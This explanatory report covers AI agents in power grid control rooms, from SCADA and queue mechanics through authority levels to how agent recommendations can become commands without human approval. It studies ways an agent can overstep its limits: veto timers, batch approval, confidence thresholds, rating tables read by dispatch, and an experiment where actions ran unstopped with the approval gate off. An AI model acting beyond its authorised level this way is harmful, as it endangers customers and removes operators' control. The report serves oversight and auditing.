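# AI agents connected to power grid control systems: safety and oversight

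## How a grid control room works and where AI agents connect

An electric grid has to produce power at the rate its customers use it, second by second, and deliver it over lines that overheat if they carry too much. Control room operators keep the grid inside those limits. They watch measurements from substations and power plants, study what would happen if a piece of equipment failed, and give orders to open a breaker or change a plant's output. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counts about 140 primary and backup control centers in the United States for transmission, the high-voltage part of the grid.

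Grid companies, software vendors and national laboratories are now bringing AI agents into control rooms. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and calls software tools to carry them out. Most agents so far read alarms, run studies and recommend actions to the operator, the person on shift responsible for real-time grid decisions. How much harm a bad recommendation can do depends on which systems the agent connects to, most of which are decades older than the agent.

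### One measurement in, one command out

Measuring the power flowing through a transmission line starts at the substation, where instrument transformers scale the line's current and voltage down to levels a meter can take. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small industrial computer on site, collects the readings and the open or closed position of each circuit breaker and sends them to the control center. There, the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects measurements from substations and plants and sends commands back to them. Choi and colleagues report that updates arrive every 4 to 10 seconds. SCADA compares each new value with its limits, raises an alarm if it is outside them, and passes the data to the energy management system (EMS), the control-center software that estimates the state of the grid, studies outages and supports dispatch.

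The raw readings rarely agree. Some points have no meter, communication links drop, sensors drift, and the network model in the EMS may show an outdated breaker position. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line whose meter reads 58 MW while the model shows both of its breakers open. Power cannot flow through an open breaker, so either the meter or the model must be wrong.

State estimation settles such conflicts. It searches for the set of voltages, a magnitude and a phase angle at every node, that best fits all the measurements together. The textbook version minimizes

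J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where x is the set of voltages, zᵢ is one measurement, hᵢ(x) is the reading that circuit laws predict for that meter if x is true, and σᵢ is the meter's expected error. If a measurement still lies far from its predicted value after the fit, the software can discard it and solve again. According to Choi and colleagues, transmission control rooms typically finish this within 60 seconds and solve around 99.9% of cases. Distribution control rooms, which run the lower-voltage lines to customers, have far fewer meters and may find it hard to run an estimator at all.

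Once the EMS has solved for the grid's current state, it runs contingency analysis. It removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, recomputes the flows, puts the element back and removes the next. The results are checked against the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 MW and each now carries 60. Neither line is overloaded, but the loss of one would put about 120 MW on the other. Unless the remaining line has a short-term rating that high, the operator has to act before anything fails, for instance by turning down generation on the sending side until the two lines together carry 100 MW. Operators therefore often adjust real equipment because of a study result, while every meter still reads normal. A wrong study can lead them to do the same, so an agent that only runs studies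 can still affect the physical grid.

To open a breaker, the operator selects it on a SCADA diagram and chooses the command. In the common "select before operate" scheme, SCADA first sends the RTU a message naming the device, the RTU confirms the selection, and SCADA then sends the order to execute. The RTU closes a contact, current reaches the breaker's trip coil, and the breaker opens within a few hundredths of a second. The breaker's position contact changes, the RTU reports the change, and the symbol on the operator's screen changes at the next update. SCADA blocks commands to any device that carries a tag, an electronic marker used while a crew is at work, and local interlocks block some plainly dangerous operations. Few other checks in the chain test whether opening the breaker is a good idea. The RTU executes a valid command from the control center whether a person or a program issued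 it.

### Who decides what

In North America, the decisions are divided among several roles defined by NERC, which writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards. A transmission operator (here, a company) runs an area's lines and substations and normally controls their breakers. A balancing authority keeps generation, demand and scheduled exchanges with its neighbors in balance. The reliability coordinator ranks above both, monitors a wide area and has what Choi and colleagues call the ultimate authority over reliability. The distribution utility runs the local network below them.

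One company can hold several of these roles. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is the balancing authority for about 80% of California and part of Nevada, according to OATI, a software vendor that works with it. Through its RC West service, CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Responsibility for balancing is more divided across the region as a whole, and a 2019 EMS model of the western grid that Choi and colleagues use for simulation contains 42 balancing authorities.

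This division of roles affects how many people must act on a recommendation before it reaches equipment. A reliability coordinator's operator usually can't control breakers directly, and instead gives an operating instruction that an operator at another company carries out. A transmission operator's staff can act on the same recommendation themselves with a few clicks. The second operator in the first case is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a company must normally comply with its reliability coordinator's instructions.

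### What already runs without a person

Much of the grid's control has always operated without human approval. A protective relay measures current and voltage at one point, compares them with settings an engineer calculated in advance, and trips a breaker, often within a tenth of a second, because a short circuit would wreck equipment before anyone could react. Remedial action schemes work similarly over a wider area. For example, a scheme might disconnect a particular generator if a particular line trips. The 2019 western model includes 265 of these schemes.

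Automatic generation control (AGC) works more slowly. Every few seconds the balancing authority's EMS computes its area control error, in simplified form

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ)

where NI is the net power flowing out to neighbors, F is frequency, the subscripts stand for actual and scheduled, and B is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, for how much the area should contribute when frequency moves. Take an area with B = −50 that exports 100 MW less than scheduled while frequency is 0.02 Hz low. Its error is −100 − 10, or −110 MW, and AGC signals selected plants to produce more. In the organized US power markets, dispatch software adds a slower layer, typically every five minutes. It solves for the cheapest combination of plant outputs that meets demand within line limits, including the limits that would apply after a contingency, and sends each plant a target. Operators can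 correct the inputs or override a result, but they do not approve the targets one by one.

All of these systems have execution authority, the power to cause a change on the grid without a further decision by a person, so this authority is not what makes an AI agent new. With a relay or AGC, though, an engineer can write down its inputs, its formula and every kind of output it can produce before it goes into service. These fixed algorithms do still fail. A badly set relay can trip a healthy line, and AGC can call for too much generation, but AGC has no output that can open a breaker.

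An AI agent does not follow a fixed formula. *Connecting Minds* (2025), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), contrasts earlier power-system AI, which worked on structured numbers, with language models that can reason over documents and call computational software. Choi and colleagues describe an orchestrator that an operator can ask to study how the grid would behave in the first seconds after a disturbance. The orchestrator writes a Python program that fetches the files and calls the simulation tool. If the result shows cascading outages, it writes more code to run power flow studies for redispatching generation or "possibly to implement a switching operation". Nobody specified that sequence beforehand, and the agent can produce any output its tools will accept. The wording about switching barely separates studying an action from carrying it out.

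ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has related concerns. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists language models' probabilistic output, lack of safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles as limits on their use in critical applications. ERCOT reported two machine learning tools in use in August 2025, one that makes forecasts for batteries and large flexible loads and one that detects anomalous market prices. Neither is an agent, because each only produces a forecast or a flag and does not choose what to do next.

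### The queues where agents connect

Between the measurements and the equipment, control-room staff work through lists of pending items. These operational queues are where most proposed agents attach.

| Queue | One item in it | What follows when someone clears the item |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | A value outside its limits, or a device that changed state | The operator acknowledges it and decides whether to act |
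| Outage requests | A request to take a line, transformer or plant out of service for a stated time | The outage enters market runs and reliability studies |
| Switching orders | A numbered list of devices to open, close, ground or tag | Operators and field crews carry out the steps in sequence |
| Dispatch instructions | A target output or voltage for a plant | The plant moves to the target, often automatically |

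The items in the last two rows clearly affect equipment, and a wrong step in a switching order can energize a line that people are working on. Most of the AI projects have focused on the first two rows, which look like paperwork.

Alarms attract interest because there are so many of them. Choi and colleagues estimate that a Texas transmission control room received about 1,000 alarms on an average day and more than 100,000 a day during the winter storm of February 2021. They based both figures on the number of components in the network, so the figures show only the rough scale of the problem. According to the same report, utilities have asked EMS vendors to fix alarm floods for over a decade, with little progress. An agent that sorts alarms doesn't operate any grid equipment, but it influences which alarms the operator reads first, and during a flood the operator may never get to those at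 the bottom of the list.

In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, CAISO's chief information officer and a senior adviser, explain that the information in each outage request goes into market operations and reliability studies. They write that requests could technically flow straight into those systems, but CAISO's staff check each one because inaccurate or incomplete data can cause problems in real time. If a request names the wrong line and passes review, contingency analysis runs on an incorrect model of the grid, and the market may send plants to outputs that the real grid cannot carry. An agent that helps approve outage requests can therefore affect dispatch without any connection to SCADA.

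*From Generative to Agentic* (Wang, 2026), a presentation for Amazon Web Services (AWS), sketches a control-room "co-operator" that would draw on most of these sources, including SCADA, AGC, weather and outage schedules. It would run thousands of simulations and send recommendations to the operators. The diagram shows manual control actions and automated controls as separate elements. According to CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, Idaho National Laboratory's energy-technology program is tracking how vendors build AI into SCADA, EMS and outage-management products. A utility may therefore acquire an agent through a software upgrade without seeking one.

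### What is in use and what is on trial

Most AI at utilities is still of the older, non-agent kind. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reports that utilities use AI for tasks such as prioritizing maintenance and forecasting demand, and that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. Utilities have also begun to use agents in planning. Duke Energy's engineers use AWS agents to prepare studies for connecting new plants, and AWS claims the agents reduce manual data preparation from about two weeks to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Because these studies concern future connections, engineers have much more time to find a mistake than control room operators do.

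Genie, which OATI built to handle CAISO's outage requests, is the furthest along of the control-room agents with a public record. Its pilot began in 2025. Before the pilot, staff in several departments read each request, looked up past outages and procedures, and ran calculations by hand. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes agents that pick out keywords in free-text notes, match new requests against historical ones and write nightly summaries. In July 2025, CAISO's staff were testing four agents separately, and OATI hoped to have the tool inside the outage application by December. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan said that operators keep the final decision and the AI's suggestions stay advisory. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the work a pilot.

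By the 2026 general meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, OATI was describing Genie as live in production. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a senior vice president's account of a panel there, reports that RC West receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Khuhro says reviewing them takes some 40 hours of analyst time per outage day. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie analyzes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. One agent writes the nightly report, another answers questions about procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. According to Khuhro, reviewers keep final authority.

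This is a vendor's report of its customer's results, which are about speed. Khuhro gives no figure for how many faulty requests Genie caught or let through. That is consistent with Latitude Media's report that in 2025 CAISO's first metric was time per review and that it was still working out a baseline. The claim that Genie is in production is credible because a CAISO adviser presented the work on the panel, but the evidence doesn't yet support a claim that reviews are more accurate, only that they are faster.

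OATI's product page *AI for grid operators* lists an "Autonomy Agent" and advertises "full operator-in-the-loop autonomy". Khuhro describes the autonomous agents at CAISO as combining analysis, monitoring and advice, and says that events or the orchestrating software trigger them. By that description, the autonomy concerns when an agent starts working. Whether the autonomy also covers changing a record or sending an instruction is unclear, and a buyer would need the answer in writing.

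Other tools remain further from a live grid. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* presents a set of agents that would serve as a "co-pilot" for operators. One handles generation scheduling; another uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find where equipment might fail. Argonne says that all numbers come from established tools and that GridMind verifies them before a user sees them. The researchers report consistently correct results across several language models, among them GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but they ran the experiments on standard grid models, which lack the missing meters and outdated breaker positions of a working EMS. (OATI sells an unrelated microgrid controller under the same name.)

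PNNL is working with AWS on agents for emergencies such as wildfires, hurricanes and cyberattacks. PNNL (2026) announced on July 27 that the partners would develop and evaluate tools in its Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which a May 2026 PNNL release described as a simulated control room. The AWS tools combine language models with explicit rules about the physics of power flow to reduce invented answers. PNNL says it aims to augment human oversight.

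Alarm assistants are starting to offer advice as well as explanations. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research body, has one called aLLarMa that answers questions about alarms and gives longer explanations to novices than to experts. EPRI (2026) labels an online version for a single substation "early stage", and its April slides list "Basic Suggested Actions" among the latest updates.

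The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has proposed going a step further. Its 2024 report *eGridGPT*, which it calls the first research on language models in the grid control room, proposed an assistant that analyzes procedures, suggests actions, tests them on a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real network) and recommends the best one. The SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool, SEA-IT, applies the idea to alarms. Choi (2026) showed its dashboard in June in *Control Room of the Future*, running on a local AI model with Department of Energy funding. Choi named no utility that uses it and listed the lack of training data and unresolved certification among the hurdles to adoption.

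Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes a SEA-IT example in which the operator faces a burst of alarms and the tool offers three actions, each with a yes-or-no prompt. The actions are restarting a data link to substations that have stopped reporting, re-running the power flow study because lines are overloading, and, with frequency falling, "Redispatch AGC? Y/N". The operator answers each prompt with the same keystroke. Restarting the link affects communications, and re-running the study changes nothing outside the computer. Redispatching AGC changes the output of power plants, and the slide does not specify what software, if any, would run after a yes.

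## How a recommendation becomes a command

If an operator answers "yes" to a prompt on SEA-IT's dashboard, the software might write a note in a log, add an item to another operator's list, or change the output of power plants within seconds. If the operator doesn't answer, the software might cancel the action or go ahead with it. The screen would look the same in each case, so a company can't tell how much authority it has given an agent without finding out what its software does after every possible answer, and after no answer.

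### Five levels of authority

A company can give an agent's output one of five authority levels.

| Level | What happens to the output | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | People use it in studies, away from live operations | Nothing |
| Display | The operator sees it and must act through a separate system | Nothing |
| Propose | It waits for a person to approve it | The proposal lapses |
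| Veto | It runs after a set time unless a person rejects it | The action runs |
| Act | It runs at once, within fixed limits | The action has already run |

Duke Energy's planning agents work offline, and its engineers make the final decisions, according to T&D World. ERCOT describes decision-support tools that would give operators real-time insights and recommendations. These tools would be at the display level if operators had to use another system to act on the recommendations. Agents at the veto and act levels can both execute actions. At the veto level, an action goes ahead without anyone's approval unless a person stops it.

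A level describes one connection between an agent and the grid, and a single agent can have several connections at different levels. An agent might write its own nightly report (act), show alarm explanations (display) and suggest switching (propose). *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, also treats autonomy as a setting that a company can adjust for each task and tool. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) lowered the autonomy of a grid agent trained for fully autonomous control by requiring an operator to confirm its actions. An engineer could presumably remove that requirement as easily as the designers added it.

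These levels come from research on remote control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. In the version later writers usually quote, the computer suggests one option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the option if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. Propose matches level 5, veto matches level 6, and act covers level 7 and above. In a queue's software, levels 5 and 6 can differ by one configuration value.

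A single level of automation can't describe every system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allows a different level for each stage. An alarm-sorting agent, for example, automates much of the analysis and none of the action. Shneiderman (2020) reports that Sheridan later said people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected, and argues that a system can have both high automation and high human control. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with earlier criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. An authority level is therefore best read as a statement of what the software permits, and is a poor guide to how carefully the operator will check.

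Newer scales written for AI agents differ most in how they treat a person's silence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a scale named for the user's role, from "operator", who directs every action, to "observer", who can only monitor. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a level at which an agent can recommend but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At the next level, the agent may proceed only after human approval "or equivalent external confirmation", and above that it may act alone within bounds. This scale has no separate level for an action that runs unless someone objects. A vendor could describe an expired veto timer as "external confirmation" and place the agent at the approval level. But the same document rules out autonomous execution at that level, so a veto timer belongs one level higher.

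*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what its owner allows. The distinction is useful in a control room because a company's policy may allow the agent only to propose actions, while the agent's connections let it do more.

### One switching proposal, step by step

Suppose an agent is studying the Elm substation, where breaker 204 joins the western and eastern halves of the busbar, the conductors where the lines meet. Contingency analysis shows that losing a nearby transformer would overload Line 7. Opening breaker 204 would prevent the overload by shifting power onto other lines, but it would also leave the eastern half and its customers dependent on Line 3 alone. An operator might accept that risk for an hour.

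A recommendation begins as text from the model, such as "Open breaker 204 at Elm to relieve Line 7." If the text goes to a screen, a person still has to decide whether to act on it. But an agent with a software tool that can send switching commands can call that tool itself, skipping the person's decision and every other later step.

Software then converts the text into a structured record, with fields for the device, the operation, the reason, a time limit and a status. Whoever designed the form chose its default values, possibly years before anyone thought of connecting an agent. If the form has no status that means "recommended", the converter may fill in "ready". It may also enter the shift operator's name in the "requested by" field. Programs further along can't distinguish such a record from an order that a person wrote.

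The record becomes a queue entry when the software adds it to the list of switching orders. If another program automatically carries out every order on the list, this step no longer involves a person.

At the approval step, an operator should open the recommendation, compare it with the current state of the grid, and accept or reject it. A timer, a bulk-approval button or a confidence threshold can let a recommendation through without this review. Even after a proper review, the command sent can differ from the one approved if the recommendation changes after the operator clicks. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant, built around a simulation of the Greek transmission network, that guards against this. When the language model proposes a restricted action, the software issues a single-use approval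 code that works only for that user, that session and that exact action. The operator must confirm through a prompt in the dashboard, and typing "yes" into the chat doesn't count.

The token ensures that the approved action is the one that runs, but it can't ensure that the action is correct. In three test runs, the request named two lines but the model's proposal included only one. The software held the incomplete proposal for approval unchanged.

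In the last step, SCADA sends the command to the RTU at Elm. A tag or an interlock may still block it, but neither checks whether anyone decided to open the breaker. Any other program that can write to SCADA's command interface can issue a command at this step without going through approval.

### How strong the evidence is

An agent's advice can reach equipment without a human decision by at least six routes: an entry that counts as an order, a timer, a batch approval, a confidence threshold, a value that other software reads, and a procedure that assumes the agent is right. This list is inferred from how such systems are designed, not from investigations of grid incidents.

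The closest experimental evidence comes from Mylonas and colleagues, who switched off their approval gate and repeated the tests that depended on it. All 45 requests that should have waited for approval ran without it, and the language model itself stopped none of them. The restricted actions were line-outage simulations and forecasts, and no test involved switching real equipment. A test program played the operator in the approval tests, so the experiment shows that the gate works but not how well a human operator would judge the requests. Mylonas and colleagues also compared seven earlier grid assistants, including eGridGPT, aLLarMa and GridMind, and found no published description of a mandatory human approval step in any of them. They caution that this doesn't prove the assistants lack such a safeguard.

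Building control offers a partial comparison. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed language models that help run heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It found no deployment in which a model issued safety-relevant commands, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without human oversight. The review attributes this to restraint among researchers. It also found that no current prototype had the protective layers that a more powerful role would need, such as a fallback controller or independent monitoring of sensors. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of four fields including power systems, lists inadequate human oversight and limited runtime monitoring among the gaps common to all four.

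### An entry that counts as an order

A queue built for trained staff may rely entirely on checks at login. Because only authorized people can add entries, the software carries them out without checking them again. This works until the company gives an agent permission to write to the queue. The agent's suggestions then appear there as orders, and the software carries them out like any others.

An agent's recommendation can become a command without anyone making an obvious mistake. The team that connects the agent may think of the queue it writes to as a place for suggestions, while the team that maintains the queue treats everything in it as already reviewed. The company can prevent this by giving the agent a separate queue that no execution software reads, or by having the execution software require an approval record that the agent cannot create.

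### A timer that decides

If an operator doesn't respond to a proposal within five minutes, one queue may send it as a command while another discards it, even if both display it on the same screen with the same time limit.

Suppose the proposal to open breaker 204 arrives at 14:00. The agent's study is correct for the grid at that moment. The operator is on the phone about a storm and doesn't open the entry. At 14:02 lightning strikes Line 3, which trips and stays out of service. The eastern half of Elm now receives all its power through breaker 204.

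In the first queue, a timeout means "reject", so at 14:05 the software marks the entry as expired and sends nothing. Customers on the eastern side keep their power. Line 7 would still overload if the transformer failed, as it would have without the agent. A new study can now account for the loss of Line 3.

In the second queue, the software approves an order if nobody responds before the timeout. At 14:05 it marks the order "approved" and sends it to SCADA. Breaker 204 opens, and the eastern side loses power. The log may show an approved switching order with no record that nobody read it.

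Simple arithmetic shows how much the default matters over many proposals. Let N be the number of proposals, w the share that are wrong, m the share that no operator answers in time, and c the share of wrong proposals that operators catch when they do answer. The number of wrong actions that run is

timeout means reject: N · w · (1 − m)(1 − c)

timeout means approve: N · w · [m + (1 − m)(1 − c)]

An approve default runs N · w · m more wrong actions than a reject default, where N is the number of proposals, w is the share that are wrong, and m is the share of review deadlines that operators miss. In an invented example, 2% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and operators catch 80% of the wrong ones they review. If they miss a quarter of the deadlines, 3 wrong actions run under the reject default and 8 under the approve default. During an alarm flood they might miss 90% of the deadlines, in which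 case fewer than 1 wrong action runs on average under the reject default and about 18 under the approve default. A real flood would probably raise w as well, because missing readings and outdated breaker positions make studies less reliable.

Under the reject default, however, 882 of the 980 sound proposals in the alarm-flood case would lapse, including some that the grid may have needed. A company might reasonably choose the approve default for a task where delay does more harm than an occasional wrong action. It should then call the arrangement "veto" rather than "operator approval", because actions can go ahead without an operator approving them.

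Mylonas and colleagues chose rejection as the default. Their approval tokens expire after 300 seconds unless someone changes the setting, and the software rejects expired tokens. They confirmed this by presenting expired tokens with lifetimes of 60 and 300 seconds. Any buyer could ask a vendor to repeat the test.

### Approval in batches

Approving several actions together makes sense when someone has reviewed them as one plan, such as a switching order, which lists steps that belong together. Approving unrelated proposals with one button is risky.

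Such a button would be attractive at RC West, where reviewers spend roughly three and a half minutes on each new outage request, by Khuhro's figures. If an agent labeled 400 requests "no conflict found", a reviewer could accept them all with one click, and the database would record 400 human approvals. Khuhro's account doesn't suggest that CAISO works this way, but the database entries alone wouldn't show whether it did.

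If the list of proposals updates while an operator is reading it, the operator may approve proposals they haven't seen. For example, if the screen shows 38 proposals and the agent adds two more just before the operator clicks "approve all", the command may cover all 40. The software can prevent this by freezing the list and limiting the approval to the entries on display.

### A threshold for confident outputs

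Reviewing every proposal takes time, so many agent systems send only the doubtful ones to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes this pattern, in which an agent runs on its own but stops for human input at a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation or a confidence score below a set threshold. The agent can therefore act on any output above the threshold without human approval, unless another rule stops it.

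The confidence threshold works only if the score measures the chance of being right. On the grid, some of the worst errors occur when the data look clean. If the network model shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the study may solve without difficulty and give a consistent but wrong answer, with nothing in it that would lower the agent's confidence.

The number of unreviewed actions can also grow when neither the threshold nor the policy changes. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals a day, and 120 of them score above the 0.95 threshold and run without review. If the vendor installs a newer language model that gives the same proposals higher scores, and 170 now pass, 50 more actions a day run without review.

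### A value that other software reads

An agent can also move power plants without proposing an action at all. It only has to change a number that existing software uses.

A line's rating is the most power the line may carry. Ratings depend on the weather because cool air and wind carry heat away from the conductor, so an agent that updates ratings from weather forecasts is clearly useful. Suppose such an agent raises one line's rating from 400 to 440 MW in a table that the dispatch software reads every five minutes.

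The line supplies a city that uses 700 MW. Power from distant plants costs $20 per megawatt-hour and has to come over this line, while a plant inside the city charges $50. With the old rating, the cheapest mix is 400 MW over the line and 300 MW from the city plant. With the new rating, it is 440 MW over the line and 260 MW from the city plant. At its next run, the dispatch software sends the plants new targets, and the region saves $1,200 an hour (40 MW times the $30 difference in price).

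If the new rating is right, everyone benefits. But if the agent used the forecast for the wrong valley and the safe limit is still 400 MW, the line is carrying 10% too much power. At a steady voltage, its current is also 10% too high, and because heating rises with the square of the current, the conductor produces about 21% more heat than at the limit. As the line warms, it sags closer to trees and the ground.

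The control room may not notice the overload, because the wrong rating that caused it can also hide it. If SCADA's alarm limits and the contingency analysis use the same table, operators see the line at exactly 100% of its rating instead of the 110% they would have seen with the old value. Protective relays probably won't disconnect the line, because engineers normally set them to allow loads well above the rating.

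Nobody approved an action in this case because nobody saw that the agent was taking one. The company might list the agent as an advisory tool that "maintains rating data", but in practice its authority level is "act", because its ratings feed dispatch software that has sent targets to plants for years. To return the agent to the "propose" level, the company can have it write to a separate "suggested rating" field, which dispatch does not read until an engineer accepts the value. The same problem can arise with demand forecasts, breaker positions in the network model, and the outage dates that CAISO's staff check by hand.

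CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies that led government guidance on AI in industrial control, suggest that operators handle recommendations from passive AI systems through their existing change-management process. They advise more caution with active systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. This distinction is harder to apply to the rating agent, which looks passive because it only updates a table but has an active effect on the power plants.

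Whether a tool's output is a recommendation or a command depends on what the output connects to, not on how it is designed. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public automation templates, classifies workflows on this basis. In its example, one workflow saves a model-written email as a draft and another sends it, though the text could be identical in both.

### Procedures that assume the agent is right

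Even when the software requires a human to approve each action, changes in company practice can turn that approval into a formality. Suppose that at launch, operators must run their own study before they approve any switching proposal. After six quiet months, managers start requiring a study only when a proposal looks unusual. Later they cut the night shift from three people to two because the agent now screens the queue. The software is still set to "propose", but on a busy night the two remaining operators have little time to check a proposal before approving it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, makes it easier for them to approve proposals unchecked.

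CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a report that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI cited a "growing dependency" as a risk. These warnings suggest that a company should treat a change in staffing or procedure as a possible change in the agent's authority, though they don't show that any particular control room has stopped checking the agent's recommendations.

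A recommendation can also become a command when it passes from one company to another. If a reliability coordinator's operator accepts an agent's proposal and issues it as an operating instruction, staff at the transmission operator may not know that an agent proposed it, and so have no reason to give it extra scrutiny. In *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), an early design for such tools, operators remain responsible for the system and assistants are meant to reinforce their expertise. Operators can fulfill that responsibility only if they know where an instruction came from and have time to question it.

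### An audit for hidden execution authority

Reviewers can find most of these routes by asking four questions. They should base their answers on settings, logs and test results, because a vendor may accurately describe its product as "advisory" even though the surrounding system turns the product's recommendations into commands.

| Question | How to answer it | Sign of hidden authority |
|---|---|---|
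| What happens if nobody responds? | Put a proposal in a test copy of the queue, leave it past its time limit, and read its final status | The status becomes "approved" or "complete" |
| Which programs read the output? | List every table, file and message the agent writes, then trace each one until it reaches a person or a piece of equipment | A path reaches equipment without passing a person |
| Which account writes to the queue? | Compare the account on the agent's entries with the accounts that staff and other programs use | The agent writes under an operator's name or a shared account |
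| Who can change the threshold? | List everyone who can alter the threshold, the timer, the timeout default and the batch size, including the vendor | Someone can change a setting without the control room's agreement |

The second question takes the most work to answer. A reviewer who checks only the first program that reads the agent's output would miss the problem in the rating example, because the table itself is harmless. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend an inventory of AI components and the other components that rely on them, which is the list needed to answer this question. Timing also matters, because dispatch can act on a new rating within five minutes, well inside the 15-minute threshold used in North American security standards to determine which computer systems are covered.

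The account an agent uses determines what investigators can reconstruct later. The same guidance recommends logging the AI under its own identity, distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts. If the agent writes to the queue as "shift operator", the log records its action as a human decision. A distinct identity doesn't limit what the account can do, but it is the minimum needed for any audit.

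Anyone who can change the settings can change the agent's authority. An administrator who lowers a threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, or a vendor whose update resets a timeout to its factory default, gives the agent more authority over the grid without the control room's agreement. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that vendors may not be open about functions that modify standard engineering workflows. They advise operators to specify in contracts when AI features can be switched on or off, and that the operator controls this.

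These questions will not reveal whether operators misuse a batch-approval button or have a shift with no time to check recommendations, so an auditor also has to sit in the control room on a busy day and compare the number of approvals with the time operators spend on them. The company should then record the highest authority level it found on any path. An agent with nine paths at "propose" and one at "act" has execution authority, and the company has to test and limit it on that basis.

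## Choosing the task and the limit of the agent's authority

Before connecting an agent, a company has to decide how much authority it should have. That depends more on the task than on the agent. A language model that can safely text customers about an outage may be unfit to operate a breaker.

Several organizations have published voluntary methods for this decision. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations came out in November 2024, before the pilot of CAISO's Genie began, and is now mostly of historical interest. The later methods overlap, but each is strongest on a different part of the decision. Together they support a five-step procedure: describe the task, rate the worst consequence, work out how much time there is to undo an error, consider a fixed algorithm, and set the limit.

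### Describe the task

The task description "summarize alarms" is too vague to rate. One agent might write a summary beside the alarm list, while another might reorder the list and hide the entries it classifies as minor. A usable description specifies the data the agent reads, the output it writes, every person and program that uses that output, and how staff do the job today.

Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool* is an online questionnaire for grid companies of all sizes. The company first rates its own capabilities from 1 to 5 and identifies problems that AI might solve. It then matches each problem to an AI use in a catalog sorted by risk and technical maturity. The first phase ends with a risk analysis and is meant to help the company decide whether to go ahead. The laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) lets companies stop after this phase.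 The second phase covers data, money, staff, compliance and objectives, followed by an implementation plan and a choice of safeguards.

The detailed description of data flows and connections to other systems comes only in the second phase. A company that stops after the first phase could therefore approve a project before anyone has written down where the agent's output will go. It would be better to write that description at the start.

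EPRI plans to create a standard "AI System Risk File" for much of this information through *SAFERai.power*, an initiative launched in 2026. The file would record the system's purpose, data, limitations, autonomy and test results, along with the events that should trigger a new assessment. EPRI wants separate evidence from the vendor about the product and from the utility about its own permissions, connections and training, because a utility can deploy a sound product unsafely. T&D World lists NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, Microsoft and NVIDIA among more than 25 founding members. EPRI plans to publish version 1.0 13 to 18 months into the program and the full toolkit in 2028, so companies can use the file's headings now but will have to wait for a finished method.

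### Rate the worst credible consequence

The worst credible consequence is the most harmful result that could plausibly follow under bad conditions, such as a storm with two operators on shift and several meters out of service. The company should rate this consequence separately for an output that is wrong, late or missing.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from the same Idaho laboratory, calls the parts of this division accuracy, delay and availability. A wrong fault location can send a crew to dig in the wrong place. A late warning that a line has fallen may not prevent a wildfire. If the outage management system is unavailable, customers wait longer for power. The paper judges consequences by nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, injury, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff can still reason about the system.

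Stewart and colleagues also rate the consequence of doing without AI, which most risk assessments leave out.

| Use | Consequence if the AI fails or is attacked | Consequence of doing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

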